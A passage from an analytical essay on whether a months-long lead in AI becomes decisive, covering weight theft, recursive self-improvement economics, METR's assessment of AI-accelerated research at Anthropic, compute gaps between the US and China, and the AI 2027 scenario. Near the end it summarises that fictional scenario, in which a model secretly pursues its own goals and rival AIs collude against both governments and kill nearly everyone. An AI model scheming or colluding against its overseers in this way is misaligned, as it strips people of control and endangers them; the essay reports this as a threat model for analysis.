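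The table makes the case for short leads look stronger than it is, because a lead produces its full gap only after the faster pace has lasted as long as the lead. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and its research becomes ten times as fast today. The gap, measured in progress at the old pace, is half a year today, 2.75 years after three months, and five years after six months. The rival then gets the same speed-up, and the gap stays at five years.

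The weights may be stolen before those months have passed. Suppose again that the theft lag averages six months and that theft is equally likely at every moment. A leader moving at ten times the recent rate needs 3.6 months to make what would be three years of progress at that rate, and has a 55% chance of finishing before a theft. At twice the recent rate it needs 18 months, and the chance is 5%. At the recent rate the chance is about one in 400. On these assumptions, increasing research speed from two to ten times the recent rate matters more than any plausible short-term improvement in security. Tripling the average theft lag to 18 months would raise the chance at double speed from 5% to 37%, still below the 55% at ten times the speed with no security improvement.

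### What a theft resets

The leader in Kokotajlo's original argument relied on private ideas it had hoarded over years. Stealing the model weights gives a rival most of the abilities those ideas produced, so the leader's advantage over the rival's AI then consists of what it has discovered since the stolen version.

The new gap depends on how much of the leader's progress the rival can't get elsewhere:

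gap = *p* × *s* × *τ*

Here *p* is the share of the leader's progress that stays private, *s* is its speed relative to the recent rate, and *τ* is the time since the leader finished the version that the rival stole. The formula assumes that the rival adds nothing of its own. If everything is private and the leader moves at ten times the recent rate, the gap after six months is five years of progress at the recent rate. If only 10% is private, the gap is half a year of progress, which a rival also moving at ten times the recent rate would make up in 18 days. Kokotajlo's correction is therefore especially damaging to a leader whose weights have just been stolen, because it has no older private advances to rely on.

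But the reset also helps the leader. The leader rebuilds its hoard as fast as it does research, and the thief has to keep stealing to keep up. Kokotajlo had assumed that spying would speed up much less than research. A commenter on the *Review* argued that this should make a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier accelerations. Kokotajlo agreed that it would help the leader but was unsure whether it would be enough.

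Suppose a rival steals the leader's newest model every six months, takes four months to put each copy to use, and makes no progress of its own. The model it runs is then between four and ten months out of date. At the recent rate of progress, that is a capability gap of less than a year. At ten times that rate, the same delay produces a gap equal to 3.3 to 8.3 years of progress at the recent rate. The theft cap would still hold, since the rival is never more than ten months behind, but it would not prevent a large capability gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's inference from easy theft to a small gap therefore needs the further assumption that progress is not very fast, or that the rival can absorb a stolen model in days or weeks.

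Assuming the rival makes no progress of its own is harsh, because the stolen model may itself be an excellent AI researcher. How much the rival gains from the model depends on the resources it already has. Bostrom observed in a 2016 paper that when everyone has the same algorithms or source code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and something similar should hold for stolen weights.

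A RAND model supports the same point for whole economies. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, tracks separate gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their hardware. Stealing the weights would close only the quality gap. In the model, a leader that uses AI more widely also learns more from using it, which improves its AI, so the quality gap would start to reopen after a theft. Across thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions, an early lead either faded as technology spread or grew into extreme economic dominance. Dominance sometimes came from wider use and reinvested profits, without an intelligence explosion. The simulations cannot give odds for the real world, partly because nobody knows which assumptions are right, but they show that a brief lead in AI quality can matter through what the leader builds with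 it.

### Does the lead needed shrink with speed?

The weakest step in the 30-year argument is the assumption that ten times the speed cuts the necessary lead to a tenth. Kokotajlo still stood by it in the *Review*. When a commenter asked whether the ability to dominate should depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time, he answered "Maybe" and admitted that his model was "a bit janky". He said it would be wonderful to find data showing that the years needed for a decisive advantage had fallen in step with the rise in ideas produced per year. Such data would be hard to collect because there are no past cases of world conquest.

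If the commenter is right and a fixed number of extra ideas is decisive, the assumption follows, because research that runs ten times as fast produces those ideas in a tenth of the time. But a country needs more than ideas. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that even AI that surpasses humans at everything may not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time.

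A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Let *R* be the research a leader needs, in years at the recent rate, and let *B* be the time for building and testing that AI cannot shorten:

time needed = *R*/*s* + *B*

Suppose the whole job takes three years at the recent rate, including one year of building and testing that faster research doesn't shorten. With research ten times faster, the job takes 14.4 months, four times as long as the 3.6 months in the table. No increase in research speed could bring it below a year. A rival that steals the weights after six months and needs four more to use them would be ready first. If building and testing took only three months of the three years, the job would take 6.3 months at the same research speed, and the leader would finish before the rival.

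How much the necessary lead shrinks therefore depends on what the leader is trying to do. Cyberattacks need little construction, whereas a new missile defence needs factories, test ranges and years of deployment. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* names cyberspace as an area where a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. If AI also improved manufacturing, some of the work on missile defence would go faster, but probably with a much smaller speedup than in research.

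The rival also needs time to notice what the leader is doing, agree on a response, and build defences, often through the same kinds of ministries and factories as the leader. If the leader's new weapon is mostly software and the rival's defence is mostly hardware, the leader could need less time than the simple proportion suggests.

The table's five years and Kokotajlo's 30 years also measure different things. Kokotajlo's 30 years covered everything a country could make, including ships, engines, explosives and the industry behind them. The table's five years cover only AI, which has recently progressed much faster than technology in general. Five years of AI progress could be worth more than five years of general technological progress if better AI speeds up everything else, or less if the leader's weapons still come from the same factories. The fact that five is less than 30 therefore doesn't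 show that a six-month lead falls short.

A small lead may be enough where attack is easier than defence, and Sotala gives biological attack as an example. But an attacker that destroys the economy it depends on has to be able to rebuild it, so an attack that needs little research could still require a large industrial base. For a state with only months before its rival has the same model, rebuilding may take longer than the research.

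## Can AI-assisted research compound within months?

A lead of a few months amounts to years of progress only if AI research becomes many times faster, and most people who expect that think AI itself will cause it. Better AI would find better ways to train AI, which would make the next AI better, and the cycle would repeat. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that it already hands a growing share of AI development to its own models. It wrote that this trend, taken far enough, leads to an AI that can design and build its own successor, which it calls recursive self-improvement. The company said that it had not reached that point and that the outcome was not inevitable.

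AI-assisted research compounds only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner, which may not happen. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, but steady progress in chips still took more and more engineers.

### The condition for runaway progress

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) works out when that happens. Its central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Efficiency rose about 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, measured by the computing power needed to train a model as good as GPT-2.

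They state the condition in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If 1% more fertiliser gives 0.3% more wheat, the elasticity is 0.3.

Suppose a lab's methods become 10% more efficient. To keep improving at the same percentage rate, the lab must now make discoveries 10% faster, because it is adding to a larger total. If the gain in efficiency speeds up discovery by less than 10%, progress slows down. If it speeds up discovery by more than 10%, progress accelerates, and the next gain accelerates it again. The total elasticity of discovery to efficiency therefore has to exceed one:

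ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the pace at which researchers improve it, and C is the capability of the AI. ε(Ȧ, A) measures how past discoveries affect new ones, leaving out any help from AI. Past discoveries can provide tools for later work, but they also use up the easy ideas. Economists have found ε(Ȧ, A) to be well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

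The product ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) measures the strength of the loop through AI. More efficient methods give a more capable model from the same chips, and that model then finds improvements faster. If either link is weak, the loop is weak. If past discoveries contribute 0.4 and the loop contributes 0.5, the total is 0.9 and progress gradually slows. If the loop's contribution rises to 0.7, the total is 1.1 and progress speeds up by itself.

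Cunningham and colleagues call this second case a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would speed up even if the lab stopped hiring and bought no more chips.

Fully automating research does not guarantee that progress will compound within months, because each improvement might be so much harder to find than the last that progress slows. The mathematician I. J. Good took the opposite view in 1965, writing that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

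### How strong the loop is now

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, the benchmark score on which Kimi K3 trailed the American frontier by a few points. Three estimates go into the calculation:

- Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and chips that labs devote to research. Tripling the research effort has therefore roughly tripled efficiency.
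- Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score.
- To keep the loop going unaided, those seven points must in turn triple the research effort, which comes to about 15% per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9% per point.

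Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and human labour is only part of what research needs, so 9% is generous as an average. But it covers more than a year in which models became much more useful. The team believes the gain per point has been rising, and cites OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

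A loop too weak to run away can still matter a great deal. Suppose each gain in AI leads to a further gain 60% as large, which is roughly what 9% against a threshold of 15% implies. The further gain leads to another, 36% as large as the original, and so on. If *k* is the strength of the loop, the total is

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

If *k* is 0.6 and staff and chips keep growing at their old pace, progress eventually runs 2.5 times as fast as it would without the loop. A *k* of 0.5 is enough to double the speed. A leader could therefore get a lasting speed-up of two or three times without an explosion, though it would take time to build up.

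AI can also speed up its own progress through loops other than research on its algorithms. In *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) developed a general theory of innovation networks, in which progress in one technology speeds up others and economic growth pays for more research, and applied it to AI. Cunningham and colleagues use this theory to add the money AI earns, which pays for more chips and data. Several loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration can do so together. If the research loop has a strength of 0.6, the economic loops need to supply only a little over 0.4. The economic loops are slower, because it takes time to earn the money and build the chips, so they probably matter less over a few months than over several years.

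### What full automation might add

The estimate of 9% describes AI that helps human researchers. Davidson and Houlden asked what would happen once AI replaced them.

Their work builds on Eth and Davidson's 2025 paper, *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* A software intelligence explosion is one driven by better algorithms and data, without more chips. Eth and Davidson focused on whether the difficulty of finding software improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them, and concluded that an explosion was plausible.

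Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to estimate its size. They imagine that a company replaces every human researcher with 30 AI systems, each as able as the human and thinking 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much research labour. They hold its computing power constant and ask how fast its software then improves. The answer depends mainly on three parameters:

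| Parameter | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to software research, *r* | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for improvement before software hits its limits | 6 to 16 factors of ten | about 10 |

Progress accelerates after the initial jump if *r* is above one and slows if it is below one. They put about 60% on acceleration, at least at first. In the simulation, each doubling of software quality takes longer or shorter than the one before by a fixed rule:

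next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

Here *p* is lower when putting more researchers to work in parallel adds less to output. If *p* were 0.5, each doubling would take about 6% less time than the last if *r* were 1.2, and about 9% more if *r* were 0.8.

The model also lowers *r* by the same amount at each doubling until *r* reaches zero at the limit. In the median case, *r* falls below one after about five doublings, a sixth of the total. Most of the extra speed in that case comes from the initial jump rather than from continued acceleration.

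Davidson and Houlden drew thousands of combinations from these ranges and counted how often the results exceeded certain thresholds. They measured results in years of overall AI progress at the recent rate, assuming that half of recent progress came from software and half from computing power. Three years of progress from software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software improvement.

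| AI progress gained | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

If software progress stayed at the median initial speed-up of eight times, six years' worth would take nine months. Fitting it into four months would require an average speed-up of 18 times.

Davidson and Houlden call their model "extremely basic". They don't put much faith in its specific numbers, and they say that the distance to the limits of software involves a fair amount of guesswork. They assume smooth trends and no pauses for humans to check the work. They also assume that computing power stays constant, which makes their result more cautious. They do trust the broad picture that, averaged over a year, progress could easily be more than three times as fast and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30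 times as fast without a new kind of AI.

The four-month figures are the most relevant to a leader racing against theft, but they apply only after full automation. A thief could steal a model nearly as good during the months of partial automation before that.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence about the present comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

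A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied training compute, staff numbers, data on AI use and benchmark scores, including scores for models Anthropic had not released. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

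METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

This judgement rests on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, where scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, the company made roughly two years of progress in one. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

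When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was, or that other companies may tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would distort the comparison. The distinction matters for a race because a leader gains ground only if it is speeding up more than its rivals.

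METR tentatively guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible reason, but the public has only the benchmark scores and METR's word that the redacted evidence supports them.

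In *dprkay's Shortform*, a forum commenter, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph and found that it fitted fairly well with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth about 1.63 times as fast as before. A one-off jump would not compound, so this milder reading gives less support to a runaway loop.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models are evidence against a single jump. The public models alone could be explained by a step up at Mythos with the pace otherwise unchanged. But scores kept climbing quickly after that step, so adding the internal models raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. dprkay accepts that there was more than a jump, so the two mainly disagree about how much more.

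On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended share filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

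### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why in three steps. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

1. Capability grows through both better methods and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve two and a half to three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for some of the speed-up having other causes, and uses two to three times.
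2. Better methods need both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments doesn't change, the speed-up in research labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods. That gives four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing merely to sustain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the figure is about ten times.

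Cotra describes a tenfold speed-up as every researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. A team of ten people would achieve less than one such researcher, because they would have to coordinate. Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reached a lower figure from different evidence. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, Kwa found that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output under every standard economic model. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and AI-written code may well be less concise. But Kwa's estimate is a minimum, so it doesn't contradict Cotra's higher one.

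The staff's estimates can also be compared with the 15% threshold. They tripled in roughly half a year, from about four times in the spring to 12 times in the autumn. The recent trend that dprkay read from METR's graph is about 29 points a year, which gives 14 or 15 points in that time. The estimates therefore rose by about 8% per point, no higher than the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. This comparison mixes two versions of the index with informal impressions, so it can't settle much, but it suggests that Anthropic's researchers sped up mainly because their models improved faster, not because each point of improvement became more useful.

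Cotra expects AI's help with research to compound quickly, and says that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Both extend a trend of about a year into conditions that nobody has seen yet.

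### Experiments need chips

The most common objection is that AI can supply more researchers but not more of the computing power needed to test new methods. A lab with 900 times the labour and the same chips might end up with far more experiments than it could run.

Economists have tried to measure how well labour can replace experiments in AI research. Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative prices of the two, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. Davidson and Houlden relied partly on surveys. Five researchers estimated how much 900 times the labour would speed up overall AI progress, and their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times. In other interviews, researchers thought that having a tenth of their computing power would slow their progress by only 40%, which suggests that chips are not much of a constraint. None of the researchers had worked under these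 conditions, so their answers are informed guesses.

METR's result provides a rough test. In Davidson and Houlden's median estimate, 900 times the labour makes software progress eight times as fast. If returns diminish at the same rate throughout, tripling the pace would take about 36 times the labour. Under Cotra's assumption that researchers and experiments matter equally, it would take only nine times. The staff's own estimate is 12 times, so the shortage of chips seems to have been milder so far than Davidson and Houlden's median implies, assuming that AI really did double Anthropic's progress.

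That result may not last, because the first AI assistants remove the most obvious delays, and after that each extra unit of labour has less computing power to work with. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

A more fundamental version of the objection is that better methods may stop helping unless computing power keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that improved methods have helped large training runs more than small ones, by about 2.5 times a year at the frontier and 1.5 times a year at small scale. If this is a basic feature of AI, a leader with a fixed number of chips would soon stop benefiting from better methods. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because their computing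 power kept growing, in which case they might find others if it stopped. No lab has kept its computing power fixed for long enough to test this.

### Training takes time

A new method helps only after someone has trained a model with it. If training a new generation takes three months, a developer with a six-month lead gets only two rounds of using AI to build better AI, however capable its AI researchers are.

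Davidson and Houlden ran a version of their model in which the lab trains each new AI system from scratch and uses some of its software gains to shorten training. If methods become 16 times as efficient, the lab could use all of the gain to train a much more capable system in the usual time, or it could train in a quarter of the time and still have four times the effective computing power. Using gains to shorten training slows progress somewhat, but their broad conclusion still held.

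Developers can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch. In METR's graph, two internal models have the same dates as public ones and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. dprkay thinks each pair are versions of the same underlying model, and calculates that the difference in score equals about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. If that is right, a lab can make some gains between large training runs, but probably not the biggest ones.

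### Ideas get harder to find

Researchers tend to make the easy improvements first. If AI speeds them up, they reach the hard ones sooner, which is why *r* might be below one.

Parts of the process that AI can't improve may limit compounding. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which training has two steps that initially use equal amounts of compute. If AI cuts the compute for one step to almost nothing, total efficiency only roughly doubles, because the other step uses as much as before. An algorithm might also be near its maximum efficiency. One that is already 50% efficient can at most become twice as good. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up some parts of model training and progress then slows because the other parts limit it.

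Erdil and Barnett (2025) doubted that a software intelligence explosion could improve algorithms more than tenfold. Davidson and Houlden expect several tenfold improvements. The effective computing power behind AI has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a single tenfold improvement would equal about one year of progress at that rate.

METR replies to this objection that it has not yet seen strong diminishing returns at Anthropic. That is useful evidence about AI that doubles the speed of research, but weak evidence about whether returns would diminish sharply at a tenfold speedup.

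### Better at what?

AI improves fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. Much of AI research is also easy to check, because a lab can measure whether a change made training cheaper. AI might therefore become very good at improving AI's benchmark scores without improving as quickly at work where success is hard to define.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which feed back into research, from broad ones, which affect the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities can accelerate on their own. Whether broad capabilities follow depends on how much of each efficiency gain carries over to them, and that share could shrink, for example because good data for messy real-world tasks is scarce. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it mostly measures narrow capabilities.

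Narrow gains could lead to broad ones. An AI trying only to raise benchmark scores might discover a method that lets models learn quickly from a few examples, which would help with almost everything. A narrow gain may also be enough to make a lead decisive. Hacking, for example, is likely to be one of the abilities that advance quickly, because it is easy to check whether someone has broken into a computer system.

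### Forecasts, and what they mean for a six-month lead

Forecasters have mostly expected AI-assisted research to compound more slowly than this. In August 2025, experts surveyed by METR gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

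Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that there was a chance of over 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI could build its own successor with no human involved. He called this a reluctant view. Anthropic would benefit if investors believed it, though he based it on public information.

The economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil remains sceptical. In a debate on 27 November 2026, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil gave these estimates three weeks after METR's assessment, so that evidence doesn't simply make them out of date. They also don't directly contradict Clark's view, because an AI could build its successor some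 time before it surpassed every human expert.

Set against a lead of six months, the estimates come out as follows:

- If METR's central estimate is right and Anthropic's pace is twice the old one, six months are worth a year of progress at the old rate, or a little over eight months at the 1.4 times figure for all developers.
- With the loop that Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply, six months would eventually be worth about 15 months of old progress, as long as the leader kept adding staff and chips.
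- Davidson and Houlden's results give a leader that has just automated all its research a 40% to 60% chance of fitting three years of progress into six months, and a 10% to 20% chance of fitting in ten.
- Erdil and Barnett's limit would let the leader gain about one year of progress from a software explosion, however short the explosion was.
- Under Cotra's naive extrapolation, a leader six months ahead would reach superintelligence within a year, while its rival was still where the leader had been six months earlier.
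- Clark's forecast allows about two years for an AI to build its own successor, so a thief or a competitor could end today's six-month lead several times over before it happened.
- If Erdil's median of 2040 is right, today's six-month lead will have ended long before full automation, and what matters is who is ahead then.

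## Does a stolen copy close the gap?

Stealing the leader's weights doesn't give a rival the leader's full advantage, though the theft cap assumes it does. On the day of the theft, both sides have the same model, but the thief doesn't get the leader's chips for running it at scale, the people who built it or the better version that is usually already in training.

### What the file leaves out

Compute is the biggest thing a stolen copy lacks. Every running copy of a model occupies chips, so a rival with a fifth of the leader's chips can run only about a fifth as many copies at the same speed, even with the complete weights.

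The thief also lacks the unpublished methods that produced the model, and needs them to build a successor. It does not have the leader's engineers, who know which software runs the model efficiently and where the model tends to go wrong.

Finally, a stolen copy improves only if the thief improves it. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, notes that American developers release a new frontier model every four to six months. By the time a rival has copied and deployed one model, the United States could be launching the next. Elbaum is discussing distillation of released models, and a thief who steals the weights of an unreleased model may do better.

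### How big is the compute gap?

Elbaum estimates that the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's high-end AI compute and China has 15%, a ratio of about five to one. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that almost three-quarters of advanced AI computing clusters were on US soil in May 2025.

A Chinese estimate makes the gap look much smaller, but it covers all computing, including ordinary servers, so it is a poor guide to who can run frontier AI. The engineer Wu Hequan told a conference in September that China had 21% of global computing capacity and the United States 46% (Li, 2026, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*).

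The gap in new chips is wider than the gap in existing ones. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis finding that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, would produce only 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter restrictions, so it has a reason to choose striking figures, but there is also a large gap in planned spending. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in a single year, or about nine times as much per company per year.

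But national chip totals exaggerate one project's advantage over another. The United States splits its chips among several competing companies, while a government that had just stolen the world's best model might well devote most of its chips to that model.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), is the best-known attempt to work this through. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month. By August 2027 in the story, American companies have 70% of the world's AI compute, including OpenBrain's 20%. China has 10%, and DeepCent uses nearly all of it. American companies therefore have seven times as much compute as China, but OpenBrain has only about twice as much as DeepCent.

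Pooling compute takes time, though. In the story, DeepCent's group has only about half of China's AI compute in mid-2026, because much of the rest is used to recommend videos and posts or sits in small, scattered clusters. China then sends over 80% of its new chips to one secure site, whose share of the national total reaches 40% by February 2027 and 70% by the end of that year. If China pooled 70% of Elbaum's 15%, the site would have about 10% of the world's high-end compute.

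### How long does it take to put a copy to work?

In *AI 2027*, DeepCent's chips are worse than OpenBrain's and come in several kinds that are hard to connect, so its training code is slower, more complicated and more likely to fail. Even so, only "a month or so" after the theft, DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs, because most of the remaining problems take effort and testing to fix, and the stolen model is good at both.

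A month seems close to the minimum time needed to absorb a stolen model. DeepCent spent months gathering the equivalent of about two million Nvidia H100 chips at its secure site before the theft. A rival that began looking for chips and electricity afterward would take far longer. The estimate also depends on the stolen model being excellent at engineering. If spies had taken an older, weaker model, DeepCent's human engineers would have had to do more of the work.

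Running a stolen model well is also only the first step in benefiting from it. By August, six months after the theft, DeepCent has tested the copy, deployed it and trained it further.

Military use may take longer than research. Anthropic warns that a government controlling a new model could deploy abilities such as finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms "in weeks, not years". Elbaum thinks the Pentagon is much slower, and that a rival can copy a commercial model before the American military finishes building it into its systems. If Elbaum is right, the leader also needs time to absorb its own model, and a leader that takes six months to put it into service may get little military benefit from a rival's four-month delay.

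### Why chips matter more when AI does the research

While humans do the research, a rival can make up for some of its chip shortage with talented staff. Once AI does the research, a rival's chips determine how many researchers it has as well as how many experiments it can run.

A simple formula shows the difference. Suppose, as Cotra does in interpreting METR's results, that researchers and experiments matter equally:

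research speed ∝ (researchers)^0.5 × (experiments)^0.5

If two labs have equally good human staffs but one has five times the chips, that lab can run five times the experiments, and its research goes √5, or about 2.2, times as fast. If both labs instead use the same AI model as their researchers, the lab with more chips also has five times the researchers, and its research goes five times as fast. The real advantage would probably be less than fivefold, because thousands of AI researchers working at once would duplicate some of each other's work.

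In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute in June 2027 to run 250,000 copies of its best model as AI researchers and 25% to run experiments. A thief with half as much compute, divided the same way, could run half as many copies and half as many experiments.

Anthropic expects a compute lead to grow into a lead in methods. It argues that better algorithms are "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". Labs need chips to discover better methods, and a lab with more chips gains more from each discovery.

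### The theft of Agent-2

*AI 2027* aimed to predict what would happen, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. It warned that events after 2026 were much harder to forecast, and that progress during 2027 might be up to about five times slower or faster than in its scenario.

In mid-2026, DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain. Chinese intelligence believes it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. China must therefore choose between stealing the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one that may be harder to steal. It waits, and in January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic progress. China steals Agent-2 in February.

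When OpenBrain detects the theft, it is already working on a successor. In March it has Agent-3, which writes code better than any human, so DeepCent is a generation behind by about the time it has the stolen copy running well. By August DeepCent is two months behind and progressing at about half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's speed-up from AI | DeepCent's position |
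|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Above 1.5 times | Six months behind |
| February 2027 | 3 times | Steals Agent-2 |
| August 2027 | 25 times | Two months behind, with a speed-up of 10 times |
| November 2027, race ending | Not stated | Three months behind |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | Not stated | Level |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | 200 times | Slightly behind, at 150 times |

The theft cuts China's lag from six months to two, but the gap in algorithmic progress is larger than before because progress is now much faster. At 25 times the normal pace, two months contain about four years of progress (somewhat less in the story, since OpenBrain was slower in June).

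The story then splits into different endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, a model that secretly pursues its own goals, and lets it design Agent-5. DeepCent falls three months behind, and China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the Americans refuse. Yet the lead never gives the United States control of China. Both countries build many new weapons in 2028. In 2029 their AIs make a deal with each other at the expense of both governments, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone.

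In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, which could speed up research 70-fold, and replaces it with a safer model that manages only 20-fold. It loses its whole lead, and by December 2027 it is level with DeepCent, the Chinese project. The American government has meanwhile transferred most of the chips of OpenBrain's domestic competitors to OpenBrain, giving it five times DeepCent's compute. OpenBrain slowly pulls ahead again, helped by cyberattacks on DeepCent. Its AI then speeds up research 200-fold, against 150-fold for DeepCent's. These figures understate the advantage OpenBrain gets from its extra chips, because they measure only how much AI multiplies each project's own research and don't include the benefit of OpenBrain's larger experiments.

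### How events have differed

The scenario's events for February 2027 are still two months away, but some of its numbers for 2026 have been fairly accurate. Western experts did put China about six months behind, as in the scenario. Its estimate of China's share of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, 12%, is close to Elbaum's 15%.

The speed of AI-assisted research is also roughly on schedule. In the story, AI doubles the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress before Agent-2 triples it in January 2027. Cotra interprets METR's evidence to mean that methods at Anthropic were improving two to three times as fast by October 2026.

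The biggest difference is that no single company dominates American AI. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and its new scenario gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. Close competition makes theft easier, because a spy who can't get into the best-protected lab can steal a nearly equal model from another. It also leaves each American company with a smaller share of the country's chips.

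China hasn't visibly merged its AI companies either. Moonshot, Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba still compete, so a Chinese project that received a stolen model today might have much less compute than DeepCent. *AI 2027* also now notes that 2027 was its authors' most likely year for AGI, but that their median estimates were later. It adds that a July 2025 update made their median date for a superhuman AI coder a year and a half later.

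### An illustrative example: five times the chips

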